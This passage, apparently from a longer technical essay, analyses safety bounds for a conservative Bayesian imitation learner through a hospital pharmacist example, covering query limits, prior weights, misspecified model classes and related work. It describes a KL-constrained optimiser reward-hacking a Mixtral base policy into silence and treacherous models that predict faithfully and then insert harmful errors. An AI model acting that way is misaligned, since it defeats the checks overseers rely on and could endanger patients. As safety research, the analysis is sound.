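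Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compare each value's posterior weight with its own prior weight, whereas the imitator compares every model's posterior weight with the same alpha, so w appears in Theorem 2 but not in their 95% guarantee. In the hospital's model class, where all the prior weights are equal, the two tests keep nearly the same models.

### From the top set to the hospital's claim

While the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the pharmacist would. If the pharmacist would never approve a certain order, then the imitator can't approve it, and a query only passes it to someone who will reject it. A lethal approval that the pharmacist would never have made can therefore happen only after the true model drops out, and

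R(this pharmacist) ≤ α / w.

An alpha slightly below 1 in 10 million therefore meets the hospital's target for this particular pharmacist, if one of the 1,000 models is correct.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of orders, so it would be the same for a billion as for a million. It is also probably conservative, because even if the true model dropped out of the top set, the imitator could make a lethal approval only if every remaining model gave that approval some probability.

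The bound doesn't cover mistakes that the pharmacist would make occasionally, but another step in the proof of Theorem 5 does. While the true model is in the top set, the total probability of any action, including through a query, is at most 1 + θ times the pharmacist's own. The extra θ arises because there are two ways for the action to happen. The imitator may take it alone, with a probability up to the pharmacist's, or it may query and the pharmacist may take it. Suppose that on every order, whatever came before, the pharmacist has at most probability h of making a lethal approval. Adding up the risk over T orders gives

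risk of a lethal approval ≤ α/w + 2hT.

If h is one in a billion, the pharmacist working alone has a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 over a million orders. With the imitator, the limit is 2.1 in 1,000, roughly double. A more exact version of the limit replaces 2T with T plus the expected number of queries, so if the imitator queried on 1% of orders, the increase would be only about 1%.

The hospital may find h hard to establish, because it must hold for the pharmacist's worst night shift and for any sequence of earlier orders, including sequences that only the imitator's decisions would produce. To bring 2hT below 1 in 10,000, h would have to be below 1 in 20 billion. The hospital avoids this difficulty by claiming "never", but someone must then justify that claim.

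Some dangers come from a series of approvals. A patient might receive several painkiller orders that are each reasonable but together amount to an overdose, and no limit on individual decisions covers that. If the pharmacist would never approve such a series, α/w still applies, given fairness. If there is a small chance that the pharmacist would, the hospital has to use Theorem 5.

### A limit on queries that excludes nothing

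Theorem 1 should rule out an imitator that sends every order to the pharmacist, but with the hospital's numbers it doesn't. S is 2 × 24,012 × 10²¹, or about 5 × 10²⁵, and if the imitator queried on every one of a million orders, the sum of the cubes would be only one million.

No value of alpha makes both theorems informative for this hospital. To bring S below one million, the designer would have to raise alpha above 0.36, but α/w would then be more than 360, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

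The small prior weight is only part of the reason. If the class contained only the correct model, w would be 1, and the imitator would never query because there would be no other model to disagree with. To meet the hospital's target by Theorem 2, the designer would set alpha at 1 in 10,000, and S would still be about 7 × 10¹³.

Most of this looseness comes from the way the proof handles the top set. Cohen and colleagues first combine the predictions of the models in that set, weighted by the posterior, and show that the squared errors of the combined prediction add up to at most 6/w + 3 on average. A single model may contribute as little as a share α to this combination, so its error could be 1/α times larger, and its squared error 1/α² times larger. There may be up to 1/α models in the set, which brings the total factor to 1/α³. The exponent on θ rises from two to three because the imitator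 observes the pharmacist only when it queries. Cohen and colleagues call this route "fairly circuitous" and are unsure whether it can be shortened.

They also suggest a partial remedy, in which the designer begins with a long run of queries and treats the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true model's weight would usually be much higher by then, unless most models behave almost identically during the run. A higher weight would allow a larger alpha for the same level of safety. But as the case with w equal to 1 shows, the remedy could never bring S below one million for this hospital.

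Exceeding the limit on queries is less serious than exceeding the limit on risk, because too many queries would waste the pharmacist's time without endangering patients. The hospital can also count queries during a short pilot, but it can't show by testing that lethal approvals are rare enough. The safety case can therefore use the proof to limit the risk of lethal approvals and the pilot to measure the number of queries.

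### The same calculation for the travel agent

The toy problem of Cohen and colleagues has both theoretical limits and an actual number of queries. Their simulated travel agent answers each client's request with four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients give 12 such probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models. The 16 combinations of choices, plus doing nothing, make 17 actions. With equal prior weights and the paper's alpha of 10⁻¹⁴, the theorems give the following limits.

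| | Pharmacist | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the class | 1,000 | 531,441 |
| Alpha | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Steps | 1,000,000 | 32,768 |
| Limit on the chance that the true model drops out (α/w) | 1 in 10,000 | about 5 in a billion |
| Limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities (S) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| The same sum if the imitator queried at every step | 1,000,000 | 32,768 |
| Value of p below which Theorem 5 limits the risk to less than 1 | e^(−3.6 × 10¹²) | e^(−6 × 10¹⁹) |

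The simulated imitator made about 487 queries per run, and the sum of the cubed probabilities can't exceed the sum of the probabilities. Theorem 1 therefore overstates the true figure over these steps by a factor of at least 10⁴⁷.

A rough calculation gives a much better prediction. The hardest models to eliminate differ from the truth in a single probability, with 1/3 in place of 2/3 or the reverse. On average, three queries about the client in question halve such a model's weight relative to the true model's. A model drops out when its relative weight falls to about 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 46.5 halvings, or 140 queries. Three clients would therefore take about 420 queries, fairly close to the 487 in the simulation. By this reasoning, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so a much smaller α would require relatively few extra queries. The estimate assumes that each query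 is informative, however. A model of the pharmacist that differs from the truth only on orders that arrive once a year would remain in the top set for many years.

In one run, the imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps because it had not yet eliminated these models. The true travel agent would answer a request from the second client with a certain combination of choices about 22% of the time, but the imitator chose that combination on its own with a probability of only 11%. A rival model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight caused the difference.

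Theorem 5 gives no useful limit in the toy problem. For the limit to fall below 1, p would have to be smaller than e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), a decimal with more than 20 billion billion zeros after the point. The least likely possible history of 32,768 steps has a probability of about 10^(−102,000), which is far larger. Every event in this problem is therefore either impossible under the travel agent, in which case α/w already covers it, or too likely for Theorem 5 to give a limit below 1.

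A better limit on queries wouldn't fully solve this. Each step can multiply the probability of a bad history by up to 1 + θ, where θ is the query probability at that step. If the query probabilities add up to 487, the product could reach e^487, or about 10²¹¹. The argument would still work only for events with a probability below about 1 in 10²¹¹.

The α/w bound does cover part of the clients' behaviour. A client who insists on a Michelin star every time quits after one recommendation without it. The travel agent would never make that recommendation, so the chance that the imitator ever does is at most 5 in a billion. Other clients quit because a long series of recommendations no longer fits their tastes, which could happen by bad luck even with the real travel agent. For them, the evidence is the simulation, in which nobody quit. But it had only 20 runs, so at 95% confidence the risk that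 someone quits could still be as high as 14% per run.

### An optimiser can exploit an averaging imitator

A vendor may want a system that does more than copy the pharmacist, such as clear orders quickly. Reinforcement learning commonly rewards the result and penalises the system for straying from a base policy, which is often an imitation of people. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the system's behaviour from the base policy, measured in nats. If the base policy would take an action with probability 1 in 1,000 and the system takes it with certainty, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

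Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this constraint can be weak if the base policy averages its models, as an ordinary Bayesian imitator does. Suppose 999 of the hospital's models would never approve a certain lethal order, one always would, and no similar order has come up before. If the models still have equal weight, their average gives approval a probability of 1 in 1,000. Even without an optimiser, the averaging imitator's risk of approving this one order would be ten times the total risk the hospital allows across a million orders. An optimiser that gains from approvals could approve it with certainty for a penalty of 6.9 nats. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real pharmacist, who would never approve the order.

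Training doesn't remove the problem. It makes the imitator good at predicting the pharmacist's behaviour, but the imitator loses almost no predictive accuracy by giving a small probability to something the pharmacist never does. An optimiser can then take that action with the same small probability and no penalty, or take it more often for a modest penalty.

The paper's main theorem describes how this happens with a very rich class, which contains every computable model and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any model of the demonstrator, the class also contains a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, then pursues high reward. The variant's program needs only a few extra lines to describe the event and the reward, so its prior weight isn't much smaller than the original's. Until the event happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount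 of data can separate them. When it happens, variants that pursue reward make up a noticeable share of the average. The optimiser can follow them at a penalty that depends on the length of the extra lines, not on the amount of training data.

More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and the researchers prove that this process is slower than any computable function that grows without limit. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the hospital's 1,000 models, since a designer could leave such variants out. But a designer who enlarges the class to make sure it contains the real pharmacist may include them.

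Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model much weaker than those of 2026. Their system played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the system earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the base policy. They limited the system's divergence from the base policy to 10 nats per conversation in some training runs and 20 in others.

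With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which the scoring program scored at a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and increased its reward. It used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, because once the conversation consisted of empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher changed in the same way, but with less success.

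A budget of ten nats lets a system always do something that the base policy would do in only about 1 in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 of the human conversations behind such a model. If they are right, the system stayed within its budget when measured against the imitation but exceeded it when measured against the people. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence became no less frequent. A per-word limit would therefore be misleading, so they recommend that developers watch the total.

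The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compare the transcripts. It preferred the unoptimised base policy in about 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat system and 85% with the 10-nat system. This evidence is modest because it comes from one reward and six trained systems (the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little), and because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian average. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the experiment didn't test the theorem's premise that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward is simple in general. It does show that an optimiser can steer an imitation, with only a small KL divergence, into behaviour that its human sources would hardly ever show.

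Replacing the average with the minimum over the top set closes this gap in theory. While the true model is in the set, the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for any action, so any behaviour within a given budget of the minimum is also within that budget of the demonstrator. An action with probability zero for the pharmacist has an infinite penalty, so the optimiser can't take it. The chance that this protection ever fails is again at most α/w, so adding an optimiser doesn't change the hospital's bound for approvals that the pharmacist would never make.

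The bound of α/w + 2hT doesn't hold in the same way under optimisation. If the pharmacist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a particular error at some point in a million orders, an optimiser with a budget of 10 nats could make that error certain, even if the model of the pharmacist is perfect. The hospital would have to rely entirely on there being actions that the pharmacist would never take.

Nobody had built such a system at a useful scale when Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote, because they knew of no practical way to compute the minimum over the top set for a large model. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the minimum, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the collection covers all the serious possibilities. The minimum can also be zero for every action, so the system must be able to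 stop and query the demonstrator.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler agent that needs no model of the demonstrator. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very large loss, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. It hands control to a demonstrator whenever the value it expects from its best plan falls below a threshold, and also at random times that become rarer. They prove that the agent's own planning never causes a bad event that a short program could detect unless a demonstrator has already caused it.

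This guarantee helps the hospital because it doesn't depend on the pharmacist's prior weight. But it protects against events that are simple to describe and have never happened, whereas the hospital's claim is about what this pharmacist would never do. Once the pharmacist has approved a high dose for one patient, the guarantee no longer covers approving a high dose. If the pharmacist would refuse the same dose for a second patient, the guarantee protects that patient only if a short program can tell the two cases apart.

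## How much prior weight the actual person has

The bound of α/w helps the hospital only if the designer can establish a lower bound on w before the system starts, because meeting the target of 1 in 10,000 requires α to be at most one ten-thousandth of w. If the designer underestimates w, α will be smaller than necessary and the pharmacist will answer some extra queries, but if the designer overestimates it, the safety claim may be false. With α at 1 in 10 million, the bound on the risk is 1 in 10,000 when w is 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 10 when w is 1 in a million. When w is below 1 in 10 million, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

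Cohen and colleagues recommend setting alpha a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they "cannot offer general guidance" on estimating w because it depends entirely on the prior. The guardrail proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues requires the same estimate for the true theory.

The pharmacist example avoids the difficulty because it has only 1,000 equally weighted models. A designer who doubts that 1,000 models are enough will want a larger class. If pharmacists can differ in 40 yes-or-no habits, a class with one model for each combination has about 1.1 trillion models. With equal weights, w is 1 in 1.1 trillion, and alpha has to be about 1 in 11 quadrillion.

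Cohen and colleagues mention a far larger class, which contains every program that could describe a demonstrator's behaviour. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing one. Two designers who chose different languages could therefore give the same pharmacist very different weights.

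### A case that needs 1/w queries

Michael Cohen presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a case in which the imitator takes a lot of computation to run because w is small.

Suppose an imitator has N hypotheses about a perfectly consistent human, and only one is correct. It faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction and only the correct one disagrees. On each of the others, one bad hypothesis is wrong and the rest are right. The imitator therefore always sees N − 1 hypotheses agree and one disagree, and it can't tell when the one that disagrees is correct. To be safe, it must query the human on all N decisions, which is 1/w queries if each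 hypothesis has prior weight w.

Cohen pointed out that the decisions aren't quite alike, since earlier answers will have eliminated some bad hypotheses, but agreed with the conclusion. For the hospital, it would mean about 1,000 queries in a million orders, which the staff could easily handle. But Christiano thought that w for a real human was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), the chance of correctly guessing 100 trillion coin tosses in a row. An imitator that needed about 1/w queries would never finish making them.

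A figure like that applies to a class whose models describe a human in enormous detail. The hospital needs to model only the pharmacist's decisions on drug orders, so the designer can merge all the models that agree on every such decision and add up their weights. The merged weight could be much larger, though nobody has calculated it for a real person.

Cohen's main reply was that Christiano's case is "pretty preposterous" in the real world, because most wrong models make mistakes early and often. If each answer halves the weight on wrong models, ten answers raise the correct model's share from 0.001 to about one half. The number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. In Christiano's case, each answer removes one model, so eliminating all the wrong ones takes 999 answers.

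This helps less when w is 2^(−10¹⁴), which would take 100 trillion halvings. Cohen's example of an observation was a whole paragraph of text, which could rule out far more than half of the models, but a pharmacist's yes or no usually rules out half at best.

Cohen expected the fast phase to end, if it ever does, when the only serious rivals left are treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a well-chosen moment and then make a harmful false prediction. A very rich class may include them because a program can simulate an intelligent agent with its own goals, and such an agent could predict accurately for years to keep its weight high. Once the fast phase ends, Cohen argued, the number of queries depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the correct model's weight, and no longer on w.

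Christiano replied that if the safety argument relies on the fast phase, the theorem should cover it. Cohen agreed, but feared that in formalizing it he would just "write out in math what I said in English, and name it Assumption 2". In a safety case, that would be one more assumption to justify, alongside realizability.

### Kosoy's three-way rule

In a comment on Cohen's post, Kosoy sketched an algorithm whose resource requirements depend on this ratio. Kosoy assumed that there are two possible actions and that every hypothesis predicts one with certainty. The true hypothesis has prior weight at least δ, and the malign hypotheses, which include the treacherous ones, have a combined weight of at most ε. The designer knows both δ and ε and starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below δ.

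For each decision, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict "reject", and p₁ the weight of those that predict "approve". The rule has three parts:

- Reject if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts approval.
- Approve if p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts rejection.
- Otherwise, query the human and discard every hypothesis that was wrong.

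When one side leads by more than ε, it would still lead if all the malign hypotheses were removed, so those hypotheses can't change what the system does. Kosoy also assumes that a system with no malign hypotheses would be safe and that a query never makes a safe system unsafe.

Queries happen only when the two sides are within ε of each other. While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, this means that the sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. Reducing the total from 1 to about ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, and only about ε/δ of those can be left. The total is roughly

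log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.001, this gives a limit of about 7 + 10 = 17 queries. But Christiano thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The limit would then be about 10³⁰ queries, which is 10²⁴ times the number of orders the hospital will ever send to the system.

People also sometimes decide the same case differently. Christiano expected that this would require squaring the ratio, because a treacherous model could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making one clear mistake. In the first example, squaring would raise the second term from 10 to 100. He also expected the rule to need a lot of computation, since it requires running many hypotheses, while an efficient system would normally run one most of the time.

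Kosoy's rule also gives the hospital less protection than it needs. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 models describe less careful pharmacists who would approve a certain lethal dose, while the other 400, including the model of the real pharmacist, describe pharmacists who never would. No model is malign, but approval leads by 0.2, so the system approves the order without a query and the hospital's claim fails. Kosoy excludes this case by assuming that non-malign hypotheses are safe. A related problem, raised in another comment in the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussion, is that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

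To cover the hospital's claim, the designer would have to treat as malign every model that might approve a lethal order this pharmacist would refuse. Because the designer doesn't know the pharmacist, that could include any of the other 999 models. With ε at 0.999, the system queries the pharmacist on every disagreement, and the limit on queries returns to about 1,000. If Christiano is right about squaring the ratio, an inconsistent pharmacist could face about a million queries, one for every order.

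### How large the ratio might be

Christiano's figure of 2¹⁰⁰ comes from program lengths. If a realistic model of a human takes a trillion bits, the shortest treacherous model might easily be 100 bits shorter than the shortest correct one. That is a difference of only one part in ten billion, but each bit saved doubles a model's prior weight, so the treacherous model would have about 10³⁰ times the weight of the correct one.

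Cohen guessed the opposite. A treacherous model must work out what the human would do and also decide when to give a false answer, so removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest model. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. A simulated agent might likewise find a better way of predicting humans than the designer's prior provides, without anyone having to write that method out in full.

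Cohen and Hutter (2025) return to the dispute in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they consider a version of Christiano's argument. In this version, simulated beings choose a world at random from those worth influencing, reproduce the human data from that world, and later insert a harmful error. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model could draw a world from the same distribution without simulating the beings, which should take a shorter program. Both models also have to specify where in the world the data come from, so simulating the beings doesn't shorten that part of the program. They think the disagreement is about how many of these harmful models there are and how much weight a predictor would give them. They give reasons to expect a low ratio, but no number that a designer could use for ε/δ.

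Kosoy suggested a prior that would remove one possible advantage of treacherous models. A model must specify both the laws of a world and rules that locate the data within it. A treacherous model might shorten the locating rules by describing beings who pick a place worth attacking. Kosoy's prior would still favour short programs for the laws, but it would allow the locating rules any length up to a large fixed limit, provided they were easy to compute, so a model would gain nothing by shortening them. Christiano worried that treacherous models could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought that most flaws would affect correct and treacherous models about equally.

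This dispute hardly matters for the 1,000 pharmacist models, because a designer can inspect simple rules about doses and interactions and confirm that none contains a simulated agent. It matters when the designer uses a class of general programs or large neural networks to be more certain of including the real pharmacist.

Even then, in Cohen's design, a high ratio mainly causes delay. While the correct model is in the top set, a treacherous model that predicts a lethal approval can cause only a query or a rejection. Christiano argued that with a billion treacherous models and a limit of a billion queries, the imitator's expected loss would be at least the loss from the billionth-best opportunity for harm. Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, since any disagreement in the top set can trigger a query. In Cohen's account, the treacherous models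 can then succeed only if the operators run out of patience and raise alpha. A hospital with a long queue of queries will be tempted to raise it, so the safety case should fix alpha and require a new assessment before any increase.

### Pre-training on the pharmacist's decisions

The posterior after a long run of the pharmacist's own decisions can be used as the new prior. This can raise a tiny w, but not always by much. Cohen and colleagues describe two extremes. If half of the models confidently predict one decision and half predict the other, the correct model's weight nearly doubles with each decision observed. If only one model is wrong on each decision, the weight hardly changes. With 1,000 consistent models, 100 decisions of the second kind eliminate 100 models and raise the correct model's weight from 0.001 to about 0.0011.

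Real records would probably contain both kinds. A few hundred ordinary orders might eliminate every model that is too strict about kidney function or too relaxed about common interactions. But suppose nine models match the pharmacist on everything except methotrexate for daily use, which they would approve. If one in 50,000 orders is of this type, a record of 5,000 decisions has about a 10% chance of including one. Without one, the correct model and these nine still have equal weights, so the correct model's weight can't rise above 10%, however many ordinary orders the pharmacist handles.

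The safety case is about rare, lethal orders. Pre-training quickly removes models that are wrong about routine work, but most of those would never have caused a death. The models that could cause one are hard to remove because they differ from the pharmacist only on lethal orders.

In a class of general programs, the lookalikes can keep the correct model's weight far below 10%. In the proof by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, a model and its variant keep the same relative weights until the event that distinguishes them. If one lookalike's program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, the correct model's weight stays below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ until that event. The designer then faces again the question that Christiano and Cohen couldn't settle.

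Pre-training can also mislead the assessor, who can see the posterior weights but doesn't know which model is correct. In the earlier example with three models, model A held 98% of the weight after some months, while model C, the correct model of the pharmacist, held 0.001%. A designer who took 98% as the new w might raise alpha to nearly 1 in 10,000. Model C would immediately drop out of the top set, and the imitator could approve daily methotrexate once in a million such orders. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the correct model's weight ever falls that far, to a hundredth of its starting value, is at most 1 in 100, but that bound is 100 times the hospital's limit.

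With a small class, the vendor can avoid this trap by testing every model, without knowing which one describes the pharmacist. For each model, a computer simulates a pharmacist who behaves exactly as the model predicts, runs through the training orders and records the model's final weight. Suppose that each of the 1,000 models reaches at least 10% in all but 1 in 20,000 runs. The designer can then set alpha at 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times higher than before. The correct model has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling short of 10% and at most another 1 in 20,000 chance of dropping out later, so the total risk is at most 1 in 10,000, which meets the target. To show with 95% confidence that a model falls short this rarely, the vendor would need about 60,000 runs of it without a failure. Testing all the models would take about 60 million runs, which is practical if the models are simple.

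If some models fail this test because they have too many lookalikes, the vendor can add invented orders to the training set. A single refusal of daily methotrexate would eliminate all nine lookalikes in the example. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier imitators that could ask the demonstrator about any situation on a fixed list, whether or not it had come up. Invented orders help only with dangers someone has thought of, and a few refusals can't show whether a pharmacist would never approve the order or would approve it once in a million times.

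### Evidence an assessor can ask for

The simplest evidence about w is the complete list of prior weights. If the class is finite, the smallest weight on the list is a lower bound on w for anyone in the class. An infinite class has no positive lower bound, because its weights add up to one and so get arbitrarily close to zero. The vendor can create a lower bound by discarding every model whose weight is below some δ, as Kosoy does. The assessor then knows that w is at least δ if the pharmacist's model is in the remaining class, but not whether it is.

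When the prior depends on program length, the assessor can ask for a program that behaves like the pharmacist. Its length gives a lower bound on w, but the bound isn't very useful. A one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits and a weight of around 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸. Alpha would have to be 10,000 times smaller than that, and the program would have to match the pharmacist exactly, including on the rare orders.

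Neural networks start training from random parameters, and the distribution of those parameters can serve as a prior over behaviour even though there is no list of models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an efficient way to estimate how likely random parameters are to produce a network that behaves almost like a given trained one. In one test, on the small language model Pythia 31M, a network met this standard if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was at most 0.01 nats.

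Such an estimate could be much too high for the hospital, because it measures the weight of all models close to the trained network, while the bound depends on the weight of models that match the pharmacist. A network that approves one lethal order in a thousand can be within about 0.001 nats of one that never does, so the estimate would count both. The trained network may also differ from the pharmacist in ways that the training data didn't reveal.

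A vendor could also fit the class to the records of, say, 50 other pharmacists and report the prior weight of the best model for each. If many of them matched only models with weights far below 0.001, the assessor would have good reason to reject the vendor's estimate of w. If all 50 matched models with higher weights, the estimate would be more credible for pharmacists in general, but the hospital's own pharmacist could still have unusual habits and a much lower weight.

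## Whether the actual person is in the model class and stays there

The records of 50 other pharmacists could also reveal a pharmacist whom no model in the class describes, which is a worse problem than a low prior weight. For that person, w is zero and α/w is undefined. More data can't help, because updating multiplies the weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero. No guarantee then applies, and Cohen and colleagues don't address even demonstrators who are almost in the class.

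### Two models that are both wrong

Suppose the class has only two models, A and B, with equal weight, and alpha is 1 in 10 million. Both match the pharmacist exactly except on two kinds of order. The table gives the probability of approval.

| Order | How common | Pharmacist | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline dose for a patient with weak kidneys | 1 in 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
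| Methotrexate for daily use | 1 in 50,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |

Model A checks the size of each dose but almost never how often the patient takes it.

At first, both models are in the top set. On a borderline dose, the imitator approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.3. B's weight relative to A's rises by half each time the pharmacist approves and falls by three quarters each time the pharmacist rejects. Ten typical answers (seven approvals and three rejections) reduce it to about 27% of its starting value. B drops out of the top set after about 120 answers, which takes roughly 4,000 orders.

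The probabilities in a single model add up to one, which leaves no probability of querying, so the imitator never queries again. About 20 of the remaining orders are for daily methotrexate, and the imitator approves each with probability 0.999. A lethal approval is therefore almost certain, even though α/w is 1 in 5 million for both models in the class.

An early order for daily methotrexate would probably not prevent this. The imitator would almost certainly query the pharmacist, whose rejection would multiply B's relative weight by 1,000, but about 50 more answers on borderline doses would cancel that increase. The imitator discards B, even though B is right about the lethal order, because B is less accurate about kidneys.

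### Close on average, wrong where it matters

This is how a posterior normally behaves when every model is wrong. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that, for a finite list of models, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if the truth isn't on the list. Averaged over all orders, A's divergence from the pharmacist is about 0.0023 nats per order and B's is about 0.015. Daily methotrexate orders are so rare that they contribute only 6% of A's figure, so an average over orders can hide a fatal error, just as an average over people can.

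Bengio and colleagues note that their i.i.d. convergence result can be adapted to this situation by replacing the true theory with the theories closest to it. But their guardrail would then rely on the harm that the closest theory predicts. Model A predicts that the pharmacist would also approve daily methotrexate, so under A approving it isn't a harm as the hospital's claim defines it.

A posterior over wrong models can still be justified. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes it as the best compromise between staying close to the prior and predicting the data well, with each prediction scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The posterior is then valid for anyone who accepts this way of scoring. The hospital shouldn't accept it, because a bad prediction about a lethal dose is penalized no more than an equally bad one about a routine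 dose.

Another approach is to add a safety margin. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) gives decision-makers a parameter for how much they fear the model is wrong, so that as the data grows without limit they don't underestimate the quantity they care about. Someone still has to choose the parameter. For daily methotrexate, A's error is 0.999, and a margin that large on every order would stop the imitator from approving anything.

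Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation of the demonstrator in the class rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either. In the example, whether this holds depends on what "best" means. Model B would be better for preventing deaths, but model A predicts better, and the imitator keeps A.

### Bounds that allow for a wrong class

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates the error caused by a model class that doesn't contain the person from the errors caused by limited data and imperfect optimisation. A better algorithm or more computation can't remove the first error, because it depends only on the person and the class. But an algorithm can make it worse, and recent theory bounds how much worse.

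*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies imitators that choose the model under which the recorded decisions are most probable. With equal prior weights, this is also the model with the most posterior weight. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the demonstrator's distributions over complete runs, which is zero if the distributions are identical. If the pharmacist would never cause a particular event, the probability that the model causes it is at most this squared distance. The hospital therefore needs a squared distance below 1 in 10,000 over the million orders.

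Rohatgi and colleagues show that the chosen model's squared distance can exceed that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Leaving constants aside, even if the best model's squared distance were 1 in 10 billion, a factor of a million would use up the hospital's whole allowance. In the worst case, the method learns nothing useful even though a good model is available. Another method avoids this growth but is impractical to compute. These results are about imitators that make no queries, so they apply most directly to the hospital's imitator once only one model is left in the top set.

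In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) analyse an imitator that can hand over control. It follows one policy and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies would act differently. These other policies are alternative explanations of the person's recorded decisions. The algorithm chooses them using both those decisions and recordings of the situations the person meets in the new setting, which don't include what the person decided there.

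If the person is outside the class, the guarantee depends on Δ, the probability that the best policy in the class differs from the person at least once in a run. With a suitable committee, both the chance of stopping and the added cost grow with the square root of Δ. The designer can accept more stopping for more safety. With unlimited data and a 10% chance of stopping during a run, the theorem limits the added risk of a lethal approval to about 41Δ. Meeting the hospital's target would require Δ to be below about 1 in 400,000, so the best policy would have to match the pharmacist on all one million orders in nearly every run.

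This guarantee improves on a theorem that stops applying at the first mismatch, because it weakens gradually as the class gets worse. But it assumes the person always decides the same case the same way. It also counts every disagreement equally, so the hospital can't meet the condition by getting only the lethal orders right.

### Why the error can stay hidden

A larger class doesn't help if all its models omit the same relevant information. Suppose all 1,000 models use only the hospital's drug chart, while the pharmacist also checks what patients take at home. A doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim for a patient who takes methotrexate at home, a combination that can be fatal. The pharmacist would reject the order, but all 1,000 models assign probability 1 to approval, so the imitator approves it on the first day without a query.

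If the pharmacist were queried on such an order and rejected it, the rejection would have probability zero under every model. The posterior would be undefined, and the software could raise an alarm. But the imitator never queries the pharmacist when its models agree, so the alarm would never go off.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a learner that chooses its own data relies on its models both to choose the data and to learn from them. Their bound on the prediction error multiplies the error of the best model by the largest ratio of a case's frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. The imitator's data never include orders on which the whole top set agrees with certainty, so the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

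Random queries would fix this part of the problem. If the imitator sent a random 1% of all orders to the pharmacist and queried on 2% in total, the ratio could be at most 2. But the bound would still contain the error of the best model, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. The random queries would also probably miss the lethal error, because a million orders include only about 20 for daily methotrexate, and a random 1% sample would contain 0.2 of them on average.

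Economists study a related situation called a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes as a state in which a belief and a way of acting sustain each other, because the belief fits the data that acting on it produces. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites earlier work on a "misdirected learning" spiral, in which an overconfident agent's actions produce data that strengthen its wrong beliefs. The imitator with only model A left is an extreme case, since it produces no data about the pharmacist. A long period without queries is therefore weak evidence that the imitator is right.

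### How a person leaves the class

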